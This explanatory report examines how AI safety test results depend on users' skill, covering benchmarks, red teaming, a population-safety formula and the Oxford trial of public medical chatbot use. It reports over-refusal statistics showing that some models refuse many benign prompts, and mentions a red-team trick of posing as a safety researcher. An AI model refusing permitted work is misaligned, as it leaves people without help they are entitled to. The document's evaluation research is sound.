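# Safety properties of AI systems that hold only for skilled users, and how to measure them

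## How safety tests work and how safety can depend on the user

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on LLMs. Developers first train the model on very large amounts of text, then adjust it with examples and feedback so that it gives useful replies and declines dangerous requests. The product adds other parts around the model, such as a chat window, web search and filters that block some inputs and outputs.

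Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test AI systems for safety. Every test needs someone or something to play the user, and that choice affects the result. A nurse who asks a chatbot about chest pain will probably mention the important details and notice if the reply is wrong. A frightened person at home may leave out a symptom that would change the answer, and may be unable to tell a good reply from a bad one. The same model can therefore be safe for the nurse and unsafe for the person at home, and a test that used only nurses would miss the problem.

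### Four kinds of test

The easiest kind of test to repeat is a benchmark, or fixed question set. The user's messages are written in advance, every model gets the same ones, and a grader marks the replies. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a large benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons. Its official set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards ranging from violent crime to unqualified medical or financial advice. Three paid suppliers wrote the prompts in two voices. The "naive" voice is that of a malicious or vulnerable user who asks directly for something hazardous. The "knowledgeable" voice is that of a similar user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. Neither voice represents an expert attacker or quite matches the typical user, meaning a member of the population that uses the system, with no special training in the subject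 or in AI. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an earlier version that did include a typical adult, along with two technically unsophisticated users, one malicious and one at risk of harm.

In AILuminate, a group of LLM judges (LLMs that grade another model's answers) marks the replies, so the test is easy to rerun on the next model. But each conversation consists of one message and one reply. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues that this misses some harms that build up only over many turns, such as when a model keeps encouraging a user to depend on it. Because the test uses a list of prompts instead of real users, it also can't show what happens when someone misreads a reply, forgets to mention a symptom or gives up halfway.

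In red teaming, the users are attackers, either people or programs, who try to make a system behave harmfully and try a new approach when one fails. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) contrasts this with benchmarks, since red teaming is an open-ended search for failures and its test inputs change as testers find new attacks. A count of successful attacks therefore can't be used to estimate how often things go wrong in ordinary use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states explicitly that red-team findings describe the worst cases and don't show the spread of outcomes that a typical user would get.

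A newer option is the simulated user, an LLM that plays the person in a conversation with the system under test, following a character description written by the designer. This makes long conversations practical to test, but the character may not turn out as intended. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a red-teaming tool that uses such descriptions, needed ordinary characters such as parents, students and retirees. Its instructions repeatedly stress the "everyday user" wording because LLMs tended to produce characters who resembled red teamers even when told otherwise. This tendency is a problem when simulated users are supposed to stand in for people without special skill. But the evidence for it is a remark accompanying a prompt, not a measurement, and experiments are needed to show how closely simulated users match real ones.

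The remaining option is a trial with real people. In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants by chance to work with or without the AI system, then compare how the two groups do. The participants interact with the system themselves, so the results reflect their gaps in knowledge and their impatience. Such trials can measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources, such as internet search. They also cost more and take longer than the alternatives, and the participants may not be typical users. The trial guidelines list recruitment through online platforms as a threat to a study's validity when the platforms' members know more about technology than the workforce being studied.

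*AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws a broader distinction between tests that examine only a model's outputs, to find out whether it is capable of something, and tests that examine what happens when people use it, to find out whether it is useful to them. CSET puts red teaming and uplift studies in the second group and notes that testers in both differ in expertise, experience and even mood on the day, and that nobody can fully standardise these. This variation is a nuisance when studying average effects, but it is what a study of whom a system protects needs to measure.

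### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers use the word for at least three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

One kind of safety is sound advice, which a user can follow without coming to harm. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) calls this "user welfare safety" and defines it as the degree to which advice is safe for an individual who acts on it, given that person's circumstances. The researchers took health and finance questions modelled on Reddit posts, collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had an LLM judge score each answer for safety on a seven-point scale. The judge scored the answers once with no information about the user, and again with a user profile written by a health or finance professional. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, "safe". With one, the same answers fell to about 3, "somewhat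 unsafe", for highly vulnerable users, but stayed at 5 or 6 for users of low vulnerability. The researchers did not check the judge against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but its direction was the same for all three models and both subjects. Vulnerability is broader than skill (the profiles covered debt, illness and isolation as well as low technical literacy), but in both cases a safety score for an answer depends on an assumption about who reads it.

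Another meaning concerns refusals. A system can refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one, errors usually called over-refusal and under-refusal (*RISA*, 2026). In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models whose weights anyone can download. They measured how often each model refused benign prompts (the over-refusal rate) and how often it produced unsafe content in response to toxic ones (the harmful compliance rate). The two rates were almost uncorrelated across models (r = −0.032). On the OR-Bench benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic ones, while the rates for DeepSeek-R1-7B were 0.26% and 29.71%. Airavata, a model for Hindi, did badly on both measures (40.70% and 11.70%), and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both. Most of these models are small and fairly old, and a moderate correlation could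 easily go undetected in a sample of 21. Still, the examples show that a high refusal rate can't be taken as a sign of safety.

The third meaning is resistance to misuse, which means that a person who wants to do harm gets no real help from the system. This overlaps with refusing harmful requests, but a refusal test ends with the reply, while misuse depends on what the person can then do with it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red teaming on these grounds, because exercises typically stop as soon as harmful content appears and reports rarely compare the results with what the same people could have done using a search engine. A model might produce alarming text that its reader can't put into practice. It might also answer twenty innocent-looking questions, none of which it should have refused, for a reader who knows how to combine the answers to cause harm.

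### Subject knowledge and AI fluency

"Skill" also needs to be split into subject knowledge and AI fluency. Subject knowledge is what the user knows about the topic, such as medicine or programming. AI fluency is skill in using AI, which means giving context, refining requests and checking answers. A consultant physician using a chatbot for the first time has plenty of subject knowledge but little AI fluency, while a student who uses one all day may be fluent but know little about the subject.

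Medical knowledge and fluency with AI plausibly protect users in different ways. Someone who knows medicine recognises a wrong dose on sight. Someone fluent in AI may not, but knows that the model can be confidently wrong, and so asks for the source or asks again with more detail. Both kinds of protection can fail. A physician might type so terse a question that the model answers a different one, and a student fluent in AI might carefully check the answer against another wrong answer.

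Studies often measure only users' expertise with AI or only their knowledge of the task, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) states that its data cover expertise with AI but not knowledge of the task, and that some well-known earlier findings, in which novices gained more from AI than experts did, concern experience in the field of work. Under the trial guidelines, researchers should define the study population on both dimensions and measure both before assigning anyone to a group.

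### Skill-dependent safety

A safety property is skill-dependent if, for the same task and model, the probability that it holds changes with the user's skill. For a given model and set of tasks, let S(u) be the probability of a safe outcome for users at skill level u, where u can be a single level or a pair of levels, one for subject knowledge and one for AI fluency. If S(u) is the same for every u, safety on those tasks doesn't depend on skill.

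What a public authority or a company usually wants to know is how safe the system is for the people who actually use it. Write w(u) for the share of users at each level. Then

Population safety = Σ w(u) S(u)

where the sum runs over all levels of skill. A test produces the same kind of sum with different weights. If t(u) is the share of testers at each level,

Test result = Σ t(u) S(u)

In a hypothetical example, a system gives a safe outcome with probability 0.95 for experts and 0.70 for everyone else. A company tests it only with experts and reports 0.95, but only 10% of its eventual users are experts. Safety across all users is therefore 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.725. The company expects 5 unsafe outcomes per 100 uses but will get an average of 27.5, even though its reported figure is accurate for the experts it tested.

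The test's error is the difference between the two sums. With two groups, it equals the difference in expert share between testers and users, multiplied by the difference in safety between experts and others. In the example, that is 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225. The error is therefore zero if S(u) is the same for both groups or if the panel has the same share of experts as the user population. With more than two groups, errors can also cancel by chance.

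If a test records its results separately by skill, anyone can reweight them using their own shares of experts and non-experts. A hospital whose users are 80% experts would get 0.90 from the same two numbers. Al Hasan and Biswas do a similar calculation to correct refusal rates that are inflated for some social groups because those groups appear mostly in toxic prompts. They recompute each group's rate using the toxic and benign shares of the whole benchmark. But reweighting can't correct a test with experts alone, because the test has no result for non-experts, which was 0.70 here. Benchmarks have weights too. AILuminate divides its prompts evenly between the naive and the knowledgeable voice. The even split is a decision about test design, and malicious and vulnerable users in the world probably don't divide the same way.

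The formula assumes that a tester with skill u behaves like a user with skill u, but a paid participant with an invented illness may be calmer or lazier than a patient. The formula also produces an average, so a system with S = 0.725 for everybody has the same population safety as the one in the example, though most people would say that the two need different repairs. The trial guidelines warn that average effects can mask harm to subgroups. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares the practice with car safety, where nobody would accept a rating based on a single run under one condition and reported only as an average.

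Skill can also make a system less safe. For misuse, the safe outcome is that the attempt fails, and a more skilled user is more likely to succeed. In another invented example, misuse attempts fail with probability 0.90 when experts make them and 0.99 when others do. The failure rate would then be 0.90 in a test with only experts but 0.981 in a population with 10% experts, so the test would make the system look less safe than it is in typical use.

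| Share of experts | Safe outcome, advice task (invented) | Safe outcome, misuse task (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| 50% | 0.825 | 0.945 |
| 10% | 0.725 | 0.981 |
| 0% | 0.700 | 0.990 |

The CSET explainer cites a real case of skill mattering in this direction, a 2024 RAND Corporation study of planning for biological attacks. Differences in expertise among the participants were more likely to affect a plan's success than access to an LLM was. The study used models far weaker than today's, so its finding about what LLMs add is out of date. But it still illustrates that S(u) on a misuse task mixes the system's contribution with the user's own ability. An expert who succeeds with the AI might have succeeded without it, and only a comparison group without AI can separate the two contributions. The right weights are also different, because the relevant population is the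 people who would attempt the harm. Nobody knows their skills well, and even if we did, an average would be a poor guide where one success could kill many people.

### Neighbouring ideas

Group fairness is the existing idea closest to safety that depends on the user's skill. Fairness audits compare how a system performs across groups such as races, sexes or religions. Al Hasan and Biswas found large gaps between such groups. The model Airavata produced harmful content for 8.99% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest figure for any group and model in their audit. These groups are the people a prompt is about, who may not be the people typing it. Skill is a property of the user and varies within demographic groups. A person can acquire it in an afternoon, or lose the benefit of it by switching to an unfamiliar subject. But education and experience with technology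 are unevenly spread, so a system that is safe only for skilled users may well be less safe for some demographic groups. An audit by group would then detect the gap without identifying skill as the cause.

A model is robust to rewording if it gives the same answer when the same request is worded differently. Researchers often treat wording as noise. In a follow-up experiment, for example, Kempermann and colleagues generated five phrasings of each piece of personal context so that no single arbitrary phrasing would sway the result. Averaging over phrasings makes sense if phrasing varies at random between users, but if beginners regularly write vaguer questions than experts, it removes the difference that a test of skill is meant to measure. Safety can also depend on the user when the wording is identical, because two people who send the same message and get the same reply may differ in whether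 they check it.

A model's maximum capability is how well it performs under the most favourable conditions. Evaluators want to measure this for dangerous abilities, and they hire skilled people to do it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, observe that benchmarks often fail to establish true upper bounds and also often fail to predict behaviour in deployment. Fixing one of these failures does little to fix the other. More skilled testers with better prompts get results closer to the upper bound, and therefore further from what an average customer sees. Similarly, a model-alone score, where the model receives the whole task directly with no user in between, can be excellent while the people using the model do badly, as an Oxford trial with medical questions found.

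### Two hard cases

Expert users can see more failures than novices if they bring harder tasks. Potts and Sudhof had LLMs label about 27,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of transcripts that users shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. After setting aside two odd clusters of near-identical conversations, they found signs of failure in 64% of conversations by the users most fluent with AI and 24% of those by the least fluent. The most fluent users also attempted more complex tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the least fluent, so the gap in failure rates does not by itself show that AI fluency makes things worse.

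A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose fluent users get a good outcome on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while novices do so on 90% and 40%. If 80% of fluent users' tasks are hard but only 10% of novices' tasks are, the overall rate is 67% for fluent users and 85% for novices, even though fluent users do better on both kinds of task. With an even mix of easy and hard tasks, the rates would be 77.5% for fluent users and 65% for novices. The definition says "on the same task" so that differences in task difficulty don't distort the comparison.

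Potts and Sudhof attempt this correction statistically. Higher fluency predicted success when they held task complexity, conversation length and subject area constant. This supports how the definition handles the case, though a five-point complexity score is a rough substitute for giving two people the same task. LLMs also inferred fluency, complexity and failure from the same transcripts, so an error in judging one could affect the judgment of another. For example, complaining about a bad answer counts towards fluency and also makes the failure easier to spot.

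Because S(u) is measured on fixed tasks, it shows only whether skill itself changes the odds of harm. A company that wants to estimate how often its customers will be harmed next year must also account for some of them trying harder tasks. It needs S for each combination of skill and task, weighted by how often each group attempts each task. This estimate could be bad even when S(u) is reassuring, or the reverse.

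Suppose a model gives everyone the same reply about a painkiller, ending with a warning that the drug is "contraindicated in renal impairment". A pharmacist understands that people with failing kidneys shouldn't take it, but a man with failing kidneys who doesn't know the words "contraindicated" and "renal" takes the tablets. Does the system's safety depend on the user's skill, even though it gave both people the same reply?

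The property a test scores determines whether it can detect differences in safety between users. Under AILuminate's rules for specialised advice, a reply passes if it carries a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional, and graders are told not to judge whether the advice is accurate. Because this rule covers only the text, the pharmacist and the patient get the same score and S(u) is flat, even though only one of them comes to no harm. For sound advice, the outcome in S(u) therefore has to include what the user understood and did, or the definition will miss some of the cases it is meant to cover.

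The definition describes a model together with a user and doesn't blame either one for the user's limited vocabulary. It also leaves open whether the remedy is a plainer warning, a question about kidney disease before the answer, or advice from a pharmacist. Kempermann and colleagues' method, in which a judge scores one fixed reply against several user profiles, can help catch such a case without a trial, but only if the judge correctly guesses how the man with failing kidneys would understand the sentence.

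## How a correct medical answer is lost in conversation

The man with failing kidneys is fictional, but researchers at the University of Oxford have measured how often something similar happens to real people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in February 2026, reports a randomised trial in which members of the public used a chatbot to decide what to do about a medical problem. The models nearly always named a relevant condition when they received the full description of a case, but most of the people using them did not name one.

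Many people now use chatbots when deciding whether to seek medical care. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and from whom), cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

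### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios for the Oxford trial, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario described the patient's symptoms and included irrelevant details of their life and medical history, so participants had to work out what to mention. The doctors revised each scenario until all three agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each patient might have and flagged the most serious ones, and their lists were combined to form the answer key.

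The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and paid them £2.25 each. They randomly assigned 340 participants to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3, 314 to Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) and 301 to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. Each participant worked through at most two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

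Participants chose a course of action and named all the medical conditions they thought relevant to it. The course of action had to match the doctors' answer exactly. For the conditions, one match with the doctors' list was enough, and wrong guesses were not penalized. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, which limited how much this lenient scoring could help them. Software matched the answers and allowed for misspellings. It could have missed correct answers in lay language, but when the researchers checked it against 200 answers they had scored by hand, it wrongly rejected two and wrongly accepted two. Scoring errors therefore can't explain much of the gap between models and users.

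### Two losses

The researchers also measured model-alone scores, using the full scenarios and the participants' two questions. These scores form the starting point in the table.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
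| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone and in about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants named one in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Bean and colleagues take the drop from 94.9% to about 69% as a sign that users did not pass on information the model needed. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the model-alone prompt asked for the conditions outright, whereas a participant could spend the whole conversation asking whether to call a doctor and never ask what the illness might be.

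The second, larger fall happened after a relevant condition had appeared on the participant's screen. Even if every correct final answer came from the chatbot, only about half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition led to a correct answer. Some participants presumably knew the condition already, so the chatbots probably contributed fewer correct answers than this assumes.

The models' ranking also changed from one stage to the next. Command R+ had the lowest model-alone score for conditions but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. Its users named the fewest relevant conditions of any group, although the difference from the other chatbot groups was small. A hospital that picked a model by its model-alone score would have chosen Llama 3, which had the largest drop between the model-alone test and the conversation.

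The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. People in the control group were also 1.57 times as likely to name one of the more serious conditions.

The trial found no significant difference between the control group and any of the chatbot groups in choosing the right course of action. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. The gap in accuracy between the models alone and their users was smaller here, partly because the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time on average. Llama 3 alone did not score significantly higher than its users.

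In a summary on their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement than chatbots. This holds for naming conditions, but it is harder to defend for choosing a course of action, where the chatbots made no detectable difference. In their article, they treat that choice as a key measure because a patient's later care depends on reaching the right service. Someone with a terrible headache can also make the safe choice of going to hospital without being able to name a single possible cause.

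### Thirty conversations

To find out how the correct answers were lost, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, but in the other nine they never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. These details were in the text the participant had been given, so the participant probably didn't know they mattered.

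In a clinic, the doctor makes up for this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between the information a patient brings and the worked-up case in a benchmark the "preformulation gap". It cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and history were enough for doctors to reach their final diagnosis in 66 cases.

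Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" A model can answer that question accurately and still leave out the condition the patient has. A person fluent in AI would probably know to ask open questions, which let the model bring up that condition.

The models also made mistakes. In two transcripts, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a side issue ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other) instead of the main problem. In one conversation, a model recommended calling a partial US phone number and later suggested Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, although all the participants were in the UK.

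In the most alarming example, two people using GPT-4o for the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistent answers to very similar messages, but only the person who got the right advice had mentioned the important detail that the headache came on suddenly.

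A sudden onset is an important clue to this kind of bleeding, so the model was right to take it seriously. The other reply was still a mistake. The doctors' list for the scenario also included meningitis, which can cause the same three symptoms without a sudden start, and a dark room treats neither condition. GPT-4o could also have asked how the headache began. Instead, the patient's safety depended on including one word, which someone with medical knowledge would be more likely to do.

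Even when the model had enough information, participants had to choose among its suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were barely able to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

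Some participants relied on how the model came across. Two participants in the close reading seemed to treat it like a person when they explained their choice, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Participants in the GPT-4o group were also more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to family or friends for medical purposes, even though they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing what to do. Still, participants had some sense of when they were wrong, since across the trial they tended to be more confident when they had chosen the right course of action.

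*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study of written answers, found a similar difficulty in judging quality. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the three models, while the laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. With so few raters, and half of the laypeople undergraduates, the study can't establish how common the problem is, but it suggests that a more complete answer could make things worse at the point where the Oxford participants lost the most.

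A few users in the trial handled the models well, in ways that didn't require a medical degree. One participant with the renal colic scenario (severe pain caused by a kidney stone) noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms, redirected it and reached a correct conclusion. Another appeared to hold back some information on purpose and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested.

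The close reading is good evidence that these failures occur, but the sample is too small to show precisely how often. Of the 30 conversations sampled, 16 had partial first messages, so the true share across all conversations could be from about 36% to 70%. Judging a transcript is also partly subjective. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters scored some of the longest conversations from the same trial using a scale designed for doctors' communication skills. When a model failed to respond, one rater attributed it to a technical fault and the other considered it "hostile".

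### Exam questions did not predict the results

Developers often support claims about a model's medical ability with MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the same three models on the 236 MedQA questions about conditions relevant to their scenarios. For each scenario, they then compared each model's score on the related questions with the success rate of the people who had used that model.

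Most of the exam scores were above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans. The exam score was higher than the users' score in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for the course of action. Higher exam scores are expected on average, because an exam question contains the relevant details and a short list of possible answers. More importantly, the exam scores were largely unrelated to the users' scores, so they gave little indication of which scenarios would go badly. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

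The lack of a relationship is somewhat uncertain because only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage. Scores based on so few questions are noisy, which could hide a modest correlation. But this noise can't explain why the exam scores were so much higher. Simulated patients were also poor predictors.

### What the trial shows about skill

The 94.9% figure comes from giving models a complete case written by doctors, with no user involved, so the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% doesn't measure the difference between an expert user and a novice. In the notation of the previous section, the trial estimates safety for one mix of users, chosen to resemble the UK's adult population, and doesn't give S(u) for any particular level of skill.

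Before the scenarios, participants reported their education, English fluency, internet habits, medical expertise and experience with LLMs. The researchers tested for confounding, that is, whether differences between the groups on these variables could have distorted the comparison, and put the results in the article's supplement. The article itself doesn't report success rates by skill.

Studies of trained users have had mixed results. In the trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students, most of them about four years into their studies, diagnosed cases with or without an LLM. Those with an LLM got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. But Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with an LLM did only marginally better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse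 than the LLM alone. Medical training evidently doesn't guarantee that users will obtain a correct answer from an LLM and accept it. None of these results can be compared with the Oxford figures to calculate an effect of skill, because the cases and the scoring were different.

Researchers could test this directly by giving the same scenarios and models to nurses, doctors and laypeople, and recording how much each participant had used AI before. Comparing the conversations would show whether knowledge helps people more when describing symptoms or when choosing among the suggestions. The headache messages suggest it helps more with describing symptoms, and the 38.7% figure suggests it helps more with choosing, but both are guesses without that comparison.

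### Old models and invented illnesses

The trial took place between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable than the three it tested. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound on performance. Better medical knowledge would not have helped much with naming conditions, though, because the models already scored 94.9% when they had the whole case. Newer models can improve substantially on the trial's result there only if they are better at getting information out of people or at presenting an answer people can use. Greater knowledge could directly help with choosing a course of action, which the models alone got wrong almost half the time.

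A German trial published before the Oxford one also found no benefit from an LLM. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) had laypeople decide what care a patient needed, first unaided and then with either an LLM or a symptom-assessment app. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with the app, which the researchers had picked for its high performance. With the LLM it stayed at about 55%. Interviews suggested that people let the technology gather and analyze information but still had to fit it together and make the final decision themselves.

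There may be only modest room to improve this kind of decision. In *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), Kopka and two co-authors reviewed 19 studies of self-triage. LLMs working alone were right in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, and unaided laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. Perfectly conveyed LLM advice would therefore have beaten the average layperson's judgment, but not by an enormous margin. Symptom assessment apps ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%, so other apps may not match the good result in the German trial.

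A much larger trial has tested a more recent family of models. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 adults and had each read one of 48 short cases. Participants guessed the diagnosis and the urgency, consulted either DeepSeek (V3 or R1) or a search engine, and then answered again. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no outcomes.

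Its design improves on the Oxford trial's because the first guess separates what people already knew from what they got from the tool. But its selection rules favour careful users. Participants needed a record of good work in earlier online surveys, and the researchers excluded anyone who answered "don't know". They also removed people who finished in under six minutes in the DeepSeek group, or under three minutes in the search group. Confused or hasty people are the kind of users who might come to harm, and removing more of them from one group than from the other could bias the comparison.

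None of these studies repeats the Oxford measurements with a newer model, so they can't show whether the loss has shrunk. Researchers who have tested later products disagree about how well ChatGPT Health recognises emergencies, but their tests used written prompts instead of lay participants.

The other main objection is that the participants were paid and weren't ill. A person in pain might try harder or might panic, and Bean and colleagues note that their scenarios left out the urgency and stress of a real emergency. The task was easier for participants than for patients because they had the relevant facts in writing, but harder because they couldn't answer questions the scenario didn't cover, as a patient could about their own body. The cases were also common conditions with fairly familiar symptoms, and the results might differ for rare ones.

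Records of real use suggest that people also give chatbots partial descriptions outside the experiment. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,000 real conversations in which people asked chatbots about health. They found that users left out important context and asked leading questions that invited the model to agree. The conversations averaged only about 2.3 user messages, which gave the model little opportunity to find out what was missing. Records like these can't show whether anyone came to harm, because nobody knows what was wrong with the users or what they did next.

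### Getting the model to ask

If patients don't know what to mention, the model should ask. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that not asking is the central danger of using LLMs for triage without a clinician. They describe a woman who reports a headache but doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds. The model never asks and sends her for routine follow-up. In their view, training rewards a model for continuing text and pleasing the user, and neither goal reflects how much worse it is to miss a haemorrhage than to order an unnecessary scan.

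They support this with a test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the researchers cut the patient's history from complete to 20% complete, the rate at which a model recognised that it couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. The model didn't consider more diagnoses, although a doctor with so little information would be expected to. The lead authors work at a company, Atman Labs, and the patients were simulated, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real conversations.

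Models can be made to ask users for more information, however. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes Wayfinding AI, a version of the model Gemini 2.5 Flash that Google adjusted to seek context from the user. In a randomised study, 130 US adults who were not health professionals asked about their own health using both Wayfinding AI and the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which. Wayfinding AI asked a specific clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary model. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 4.96 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with the ordinary model.

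Participants found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which system to use next time. The study didn't measure whether anyone got a correct answer or made a safer decision. The Oxford trial gives a reason to measure satisfaction and accuracy separately, since its GPT-4o users were more inclined than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical purposes.

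The earlier rounds of the Google study show how easily this remedy can fail. When the system asked questions before giving any answer, all ten participants replied, and eight preferred this to an immediate answer. In the next round, the system gave long answers with questions scattered through them, and only one participant in ten replied to the questions directly. People hadn't noticed the questions or didn't think they needed to answer. One took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Google's designers responded by putting the questions and the answer in separate columns, so the final study's result reflects the layout as well as the model's behaviour.

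*CARE-Bench* gives another example. A user writes only "I feel dizzy", and a chatbot produces a long reply with its clarifying question at the end, which a dizzy person may well not reach. Sayres and colleagues also cite research in which just telling LLMs to ask clarifying questions made them perform worse, so adding such an instruction may not be enough.

Google has also tried a questioning system, AMIE, in a clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE took histories from primary care patients and suggested possible diagnoses while a human supervised in real time. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. But as Sivanathan and colleagues point out, clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the 100 patients each had one main complaint, spoke English and used a computer. The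 patients discussed AMIE's suggestions with a clinician afterwards. The results are encouraging for supervised history-taking, but we can learn little from them about how well AMIE would work for frightened people using a phone alone at home.

Better questioning by the model would also fix only part of the problem that the Oxford trial found. If it raised the share of conversations mentioning a relevant condition from 69% to 94.9%, but users still included the condition in their final answer about half the time, the final success rate would be roughly 48%. The control group achieved about the same with search engines and its own knowledge. If questioning did not improve but users kept every relevant condition they saw, the rate would be about 69%. These rough figures suggest that how a model presents its conclusion matters at least as much as how it takes a history.

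A trial at Lahore University of Management Sciences, described in Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, is testing both repairs together. The 220 participants will work through medical scenarios with either the standard version of GPT-4o or a modified one. The modified version must ask targeted questions before it suggests anything, then list the possible conditions, the approximate likelihood of each and a recommended level of care. Both groups can also use web search, with AI summaries turned off. Recruitment began in July 2026 and the trial should finish in July 2027. Using an old model is helpful because any improvement must come from the new interface and not from greater medical knowledge. But the interface changes both the questions and the layout of the answer, so if it works, researchers will need a further trial to find out which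 change people needed.

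## What experienced users do differently

In the Oxford trial, one participant corrected a model that had misread the symptoms, and another held back information to test the model's suggestions. Researchers have since looked for habits like these in large collections of real conversations, to find out how common they are and whether they protect the people who have them.

### Fluency as observable behaviour

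Some AI fluency is visible in transcripts. A user might mention their age and medication when asking about a headache, ask again when the reply is too general, or ask what an answer left out. They might also ask for a safeguard that the model would otherwise omit, such as protection against attackers in a web application. This also takes some subject knowledge, because the user has to know that the safeguard exists.

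*The AI Fluency Index* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, counts behaviours of this kind. It starts from a list of 24 behaviours in a framework by two professors, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller. Only 11 of them are visible in a chat window. The rest include being honest with colleagues about AI's part in a piece of work, and Anthropic concedes that some of these may matter most. Anthropic used a Claude model to mark each of the 11 as present or absent in each of 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026.

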